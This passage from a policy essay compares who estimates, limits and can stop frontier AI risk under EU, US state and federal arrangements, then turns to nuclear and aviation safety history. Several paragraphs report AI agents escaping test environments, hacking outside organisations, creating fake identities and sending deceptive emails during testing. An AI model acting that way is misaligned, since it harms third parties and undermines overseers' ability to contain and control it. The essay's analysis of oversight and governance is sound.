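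The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A developer can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and decides what would make the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its estimates. It promises to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and before release it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining that judgement. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

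Signing the Code is optional, but a developer that declines, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The AI Office can still object to a developer's limit. If a company declared that a 10% yearly chance of a deadly epidemic was acceptable, officials could argue that it had failed to reduce the risk as the Act requires, but they would have to rely on the Act's general duties.

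On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. The firm in the earlier example, which expected to earn $10 billion from one release, might accept that fine as a business expense, but it would probably worry more about losing the European market.

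The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore largely not cover a European dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Department of War.

### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is first using these powers on two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about what had happened. The AI Office considered them insufficient and formally requested more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation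 and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that might open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission had not announced any by December 6, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

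Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply, because it does not cover "testing in real world conditions" and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the phrase seems to mean trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company planned these attacks.

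### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

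The reasoning behind SB 53 is that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be useless, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, with Scott Singer and others, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) explains how the law tries to avoid both problems. The law relies on developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. State officials then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

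In California, a developer's safety framework is legally enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But the state does not set the limit on risk, and the law gives it no power to block a release. The penalty is also small for a large developer, since a company with $50 billion in yearly sales takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

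Making frameworks enforceable may also encourage companies to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its model passes a particular test of knowledge about biological weapons, while another promises only to take "appropriate measures". If both models pass the test and both developers continue training, the state has a clear case only against the developer that made the precise promise. Officials could reduce this problem by insisting on detail. Ziosi identifies how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the important choices as California puts the law into practice.

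New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The short deadline could help officials warn other organisations during an attack, but a report written in three days is more likely to contain mistakes.

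Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can expose a developer that ignores its own framework. But if auditors may only compare the company's conduct with that framework, a developer with a very permissive one could pass every year.

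### Federal testing by agreement

Congress has passed no equivalent law, so federal oversight in 2026 has relied mainly on agreements and presidential orders. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before and after release. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

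CAISI's tests give developers and officials a second estimate of the risk. The agreements leave the release decision with the developer.

President Trump's executive order on voluntary early access followed in early June. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a benchmarking process that the government may classify (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

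On August 4 officials presented a framework for carrying out these reviews to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan's sources and other news reports described these terms:

- A developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release.
- The model should be close to ready for launch.
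- Officials from several parts of the administration review it.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's own employees have limited access.

The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry US policymakers.

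Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Parts of the rulebook could reasonably stay secret, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help an attacker. But neither reason justifies hiding which models are covered or what happens if officials object to a release.

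Although the review is voluntary, a developer has reason to take it seriously. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 showed that the government could halt a model without relying on a testing agreement, so a company that ignores a warning during the review risks a similar order.

### The White House accord of September 29

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

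1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
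4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, a short version of the argument from expertise. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

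The accord could still improve safety at companies that had weak controls. An outside auditor may notice that a monitoring system has stopped working, and a board that receives regular reports will find it harder to claim it did not know about problems. But the auditor reports to the board, so officials might never see a bad report. Each company can also still choose its own limit on risk, so a developer willing to accept a great deal of danger could satisfy all four layers, which test whether its controls work and not whether its limit is sensible.

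Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". According to its text, lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm would require legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

### Bills in Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a law that would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

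A duty of care would partly change who sets the limit on risk. A developer would still choose its precautions, but an official or a judge could find them unreasonable. Companies would have a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applied, though they might not learn what counted as reasonable until after a disaster.

Many advocacy groups wanted more than this. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked Congress to let the government, not companies, set binding standards. They also asked it to require independent audits and leave states free to pass stricter laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for a federal law, with a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to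 federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

In the House, Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge. Trahan argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", where outsiders cannot see or question it. But by the end of September Congress was deadlocked and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

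### Who would have the final say under the main proposals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accept that governments should have more authority over frontier AI, but they disagree about whether an official should be able to stop a model.

OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Developers would also undergo yearly outside audits. Congress would base a national law on those of California, New York and Illinois, which would then replace the state laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

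OpenAI wrote in the blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab". That principle is hard to reconcile with an evaluator that has no veto. A defender of the blueprint could reply that a veto would let a slow agency delay useful models, and that the threat of lawsuits would deter a developer from ignoring a bad result. The blueprint rules out blanket protection from liability for severe harm, but Khan notes that it states this as a single principle, without the detailed standard a court would need.

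Khan's main concern is the order in which the parts would take effect. Congress could cancel the state laws immediately, but officials might need years to develop tests, define terms such as "severe risk" and certify auditors before the new rules could work. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system was ready.

OpenAI has since moved towards stronger public intervention. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports combining collective action by developers with government measures to keep safety in step with capabilities, and OpenAI promises to publish detailed proposals on pacing later.

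Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Amodei's November plan would go further by letting the government block risky training. It also included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies.

Blocking training is harder to do well than blocking a release because officials would have to act before they had a finished model to test. They would rely on smaller models, partly trained versions and the developer's own plans. But a power to block only releases would come too late to prevent harm during training.

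Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments build on industry's testing methods but keep authority over "consequential decisions". Legislators would approve a series of measures in advance. Officials could start by demanding more information or tests, then impose conditions on deployment, and if necessary restrict a developer's access to computing power. Microsoft would also allow "stronger public control" of capabilities too consequential for a private company to control alone.

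*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November, would give the government the most direct role in defining danger. It names no author, so it is hard to judge whose interests it serves. Within six months, the government would create a scale of AI hazards and set required safeguards for each level, as it already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to their models.

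Under that proposal, the government would set and check the required safeguards, but the document does not specify whether an examiner could halt a release. It also calls for penalties for military suppliers that knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. According to the document, existing legal protections can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated. This argument is close to Justice Brennan's objection to the government contractor defence.

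The companies' proposals also suit their businesses in some ways. OpenAI would get one national law and a predictable release date. Anthropic has already delayed its own models, and Amodei's plan would make its competitors wait too. Microsoft's proposal might burden Microsoft itself, one of the largest cloud companies, because it wants cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. These interests are a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but they do not show that any of the proposals would fail.

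### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture happens when an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Large companies may ask for regulation because their smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

If the required tests and audits cost each developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales but 10% at one with $500 million. Investors might not fund the smaller company, which would leave the larger one with fewer rivals.

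One reply is that the rules can exempt small companies, as California and New York do for the main duties in their laws. In its blueprint, OpenAI similarly promises to reduce risk without "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan is only partly persuaded, because tests and audits could still be a costly barrier for a growing company when it reaches the frontier. The effect would depend on where the threshold lies and who pays. The government could pay for the tests, which would also make the testers less dependent on the companies.

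Large developers can also influence a regulator through their expertise. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its tests with the companies it will test. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. For binding rules, American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, accept public comments and explain their decision. This takes time, but it gives critics a chance to catch a rule written to suit one company.

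People also move between these organisations. Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* changed jobs around the time of its publication, according to the credits in Ziosi. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Another writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. These moves show how few people have the relevant knowledge and how often they may end up judging former or future colleagues, though they do not show that anyone gave biased advice.

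The charge of capture also applies to voluntary arrangements. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the August framework. Smaller developers and makers of open models fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

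Supporters of binding rules can also point out that developers have even more influence when they write the rules alone. Consumer organisations, which have no models to sell, were among the groups that signed the September letter to the Senate. Their support makes it less plausible that regulation is merely a scheme to protect Anthropic, though it does not prove that Amodei's version is the right one. The danger of regulatory capture is a good reason to publish the rules, accept public comments and limit how quickly officials can take jobs at the companies they supervise, but a weaker reason to let each company set its own limit.

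### Britain's proposed compact

Britain tests frontier models but does not control their release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the government's AI Security Institute says it wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards. The institute says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

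An international agreement could stop a government from approving a dangerous release that would do most of its harm abroad, but only if the agreement required countries to take that harm into account or let an outside body object. A statement of shared principles would not change who decides about a particular model.

### Whether governments can use these powers

A government needs access to a model, people who understand it and tests that measure the right things. Governments have these to different degrees. The European Commission has a legal right to inspect models but has had enforcement powers only since August. CAISI has tested models for longer but depends on companies' consent. California receives frameworks and incident reports, which may reveal little about a model that has not yet caused an incident.

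Federal agencies also have resources that developers lack, including classified intelligence about attackers, experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and secure computers. Khan argues that this is a reason for the government to carry out evaluations itself. But it would need access to models, up-to-date methods and developers' technical talent. Its own experts would also need security clearances and data-sharing agreements between agencies, which often do not exist in a usable form.

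Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, served as CAISI's director for four days in 2026 before officials reportedly pushed him out. Chris Fall replaced him. Such abrupt turnover may make it hard for the agency to recruit researchers who could earn much more at a developer.

The number of evaluators matters most when a model may be released if they miss their deadline, as under OpenAI's blueprint. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a team needs six weeks to evaluate one properly. One team could finish about eight evaluations a year, leaving 12 of the 20 models without a full evaluation. Three teams could cover all 20 if releases were evenly spaced, but not if several developers released models in the same month.

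Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers, so Congress could pay for a permanent team at each without creating a vast agency. She argues that at this scale, government assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors.

Better staffing would not immediately solve the technical problems. Researchers have no agreed way to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, or the chance that people will lose control of a model. Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and by June 2026 officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

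Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, as Nolan reported. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. A government that wants to test the most capable models will need containment at least as good as a developer's.

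The order on Fable 5 showed that stopping a model takes much less expertise than knowing when to stop it. Governments can probably already check whether developers follow their published policies, and with enough access they can test for many cyber and biological dangers. Neither governments nor developers can yet set a reliable numerical limit on the risk of losing control of a model.

### The arrangements compared

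The table shows who holds each power under the adopted arrangements and the main proposals. "Developer" in the last column means only the company can stop a model under that arrangement, although the US government might still use a separate legal power.

| Arrangement | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | Developer, within the Act's general duties | AI Office | Developer or Commission |
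| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | State officials | Developer; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer | Developer | State officials | Developer; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Developer | Developer | State officials, and independent auditors from 2028 | Developer |
| May testing agreements | Developer and CAISI | Developer | CAISI, with the developer's consent | Developer |
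| June order and August framework | Developer and federal reviewers | Developer; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Federal reviewers, with the developer's consent | Developer |
| September 29 accord | Developer | Developer | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Developer |
| Proposed: Senate draft | Developer | Developer, subject to a duty of care | Commerce secretary | Federal government |
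| Proposed: OpenAI's June blueprint | Developer and CAISI | Developer | CAISI and outside auditors | Developer |
| Proposed: Amodei's November plan | Developer and outside testers | Government, for training it considers too risky | Evaluators inside the company | Government, including during training |
| Proposed: Microsoft's December paper | Developer, third parties and government | Government | Government and third parties | Government |
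| Proposed: *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Government, using a common hazard scale | Government | Federal examiners inside the company | Not specified |

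## How nuclear and aviation firms negotiated safety conditions

Private firms and the state have shared decisions about catastrophic risk for decades in nuclear power and aviation. In both industries, the firms understood their products better than officials did, and the government badly wanted the products to succeed. DuPont negotiated its terms at Hanford with the government, its only customer there. The companies that later built power reactors and airliners had commercial customers, as AI developers do. They negotiated over who would pay for an accident, how much a regulator could demand and who would inspect their work.

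### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and put a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of it. Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, mostly because officials feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One commissioner had warned of a "nuclear power race".

The 1954 law left the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that a single agency could not do all three. The AEC took safety seriously but worried more about discouraging investors. In 1955 one commissioner feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

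A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the company's safety analysis, and then the commissioners decided.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

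The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before starting the reactor. One commissioner in the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said waiting might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress only in confidence.

The reactor, Fermi 1, began operating in 1963. Three years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though the reactor's containment prevented a dangerous release. The accident suggests that the experts were right to want more evidence, although they may not have foreseen this particular fault.

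### The liability cap

Reactor companies also wanted protection from the cost of a disaster. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but executives did not think it would be enough. Consolidated Edison said it would build its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load fuel until the government solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois.

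In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC what a severe reactor accident might do. In the worst case it considered, an accident at a large reactor near a city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts' guesses about the likelihood of a major release ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each reactor.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government promised $500 million of coverage on top of the $60 million from private insurers, and the law capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. The AEC had opposed a fixed sum because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The total would have covered only 8% of the property damage in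 Brookhaven's worst case.

Anderson used the companies' request to obtain safety reforms that the AEC opposed. His amendments made the committee of outside experts permanent, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC accepted them because it did not want to endanger the rest of the bill. By 1962 the country had 14 reactors in operation or under construction.

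Congress later shifted most of the potential bill from taxpayers to the industry. A 1975 amendment requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers. Each reactor's maximum contribution was originally $5 million and is now more than $150 million, which gives a pool of roughly $15 billion across about 95 reactors. The liability cap still leaves the public exposed to any larger loss, but each owner now has a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their plants.

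### Why Congress split the agency

In the mid-1960s, reactor orders grew much faster than the Atomic Energy Commission's ability to review them. General Electric started the boom in 1963 by offering a complete plant for a fixed $66 million, a price at which it expected to lose money. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each case got roughly a fifth as much staff time.

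The AEC also issued permits between 1963 and 1969 for 28 reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although companies had only run units of about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers called scaling up in this way "design by extrapolation".

In these larger reactors, melting fuel might break through the containment building, so safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested. The AEC had planned an experimental reactor to test them but diverted money from it to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a simulated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through a break in the system without reaching the core.

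The apparatus differed greatly from a real reactor, so the experiments did not show that the real systems would fail. But the AEC's methods had not predicted the result. The agency tried to keep the result quiet, even withholding it from its oversight committee in Congress. It feared licensing delays, and its chairman was asking President Richard Nixon to support the breeder programme. When the news came out, the secrecy supported critics' claims that the AEC cared more about growth than safety.

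In 1974 Congress gave the AEC's regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its development work to another agency. Critics of nuclear power wanted an impartial regulator, while Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted faster licensing.

After the split, the new regulator still lacked some of the knowledge it needed. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had gathered the reports and passed on the lesson.

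The NRC suspended new operating licences until February 1980. It also set up an office to study operating data and stationed at least two of its own inspectors at each plant.

### Limits on new demands

Meeting a new safety requirement can be very expensive once a company has built its plant. The NRC therefore has a "backfit" rule, which limits the changes it can demand at existing plants. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC must normally show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

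The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added the cost test in 1985, and critics of the industry challenged it in court. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987 because it improperly allowed the agency to consider costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). According to the NRC's guidance, the court also found the rule ambiguous about whether cost could influence the basic level of "adequate protection". The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 so that cost counts only for improvements beyond that level.

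Whether the NRC can require a safety change may depend heavily on the risk estimate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a $40 million change would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, at a plant with 20 years left to run. The expected benefit is about $10 million, so the NRC could not require the change unless it was needed for adequate protection. If the true risk were ten times higher, the benefit would be about $100 million and the change would easily pass the test. Walker and Wellock report that the NRC's estimates of the chance of a core melting could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

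### The 1986 safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC tried to define how much risk from a nuclear plant the public should accept. It did not start from nothing. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists earlier proposals from its expert advisers, an industry association, the utilities' research institute and a reactor manufacturer. The NRC issued provisional goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986:

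- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other kinds of accident.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allowed a thousandth of that, about 5 in 10 million. The second allowed about 2 in a million. The firms contributed expertise and proposals, but a public commission chose and published the numbers, which no government has yet done for AI.

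In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper (1998). The staff wrote that the goals count only deaths, although Chernobyl had shown that environmental contamination can be a major harm in itself. They also noted that the goals use yearly averages, which can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as during some maintenance work.

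The NRC did not base its decisions on risk estimates alone. In 1997 it required an extra cooling system in a new Westinghouse design even though a risk assessment indicated that the plant was "safe enough" without it. Koessler and colleagues recommend similar caution with risk thresholds for AI.

### The industry's own inspectors

The accident at Three Mile Island also convinced the utilities that one careless company could ruin them all. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step, because the utilities oversaw INPO and also gave it authority to press them for changes.

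INPO cannot fine or close a plant, and it keeps its evaluations private. Much of its influence comes from embarrassment among peers. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, the chairman of a large utility, said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

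In a blog post that is very critical of the NRC, Devanney writes that INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. If so, companies effectively have to join, even though they are formally free to refuse.

A nuclear consultant told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's inspections go "well beyond what the NRC does". *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book about INPO, describes its self-regulation as surprisingly successful. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but this is not due to INPO alone, because the NRC tightened its own rules and inspections at the same time.

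INPO has also needed the regulator's help. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. After the shutdown INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the owner's top executives soon left.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but several nuclear startups are balking at joining, according to the opening of an E&E article reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists. A startup with no operating plants has less to lose from an accident elsewhere, and may see INPO's inspections mainly as a burden.

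### The one-in-a-billion limit in aviation

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how likely an aircraft's systems are to fail. Engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect, and one that could cause a crash that kills most people on board is "catastrophic". The probability of a catastrophic failure must be below about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may be able to cause one.

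Regulators derived the limit for each catastrophic failure from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. All the systems on a new aircraft together should therefore cause no more than about one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or about one per billion flight hours.

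Engineers can't fly a prototype for a billion hours, so they calculate a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit of 1 in a billion. A system that relies on one sensor would exceed the limit by a factor of 10,000.

Engineers apply the strictest limit only to failures they classify as catastrophic. A manufacturer that puts a dangerous failure in a milder category can follow the procedure correctly and still build an unsafe aircraft.

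### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers to do much of the work of certifying aircraft. Federal law allows this, and in 2009 the FAA set up a programme to standardise its oversight of the firms involved, according to Aviation Airport Development Law's *DOT Inspector General Finds Challenges in Achievement of FAA's Safety Mission* (2019). At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives, who know the aircraft well but are paid by the company, check designs on the FAA's behalf.

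Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

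The most detailed account of the approval process is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. It describes several occasions on which Boeing sought to avoid extra requirements:

- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new would bring a "greater certification and training impact".
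- Boeing asked not to install a modern crew alerting system, on the grounds that it would be impractical and expensive. The FAA agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and again the FAA agreed. Hours earlier, Boeing managers had approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. The officials who approved the manual did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

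Boeing concluded in its hazard assessment that an unwanted MCAS activation could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Federal guidance was based on pilots reacting within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Four authorised representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

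Boeing also delivered most of the aircraft without a working alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It knew about the fault and did not tell the FAA or the pilots.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

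Not all of Boeing's omissions broke the rules; the company had no duty to disclose the simulator result, for example. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process (Insurance Journal, 2021). The inspector general also concluded, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

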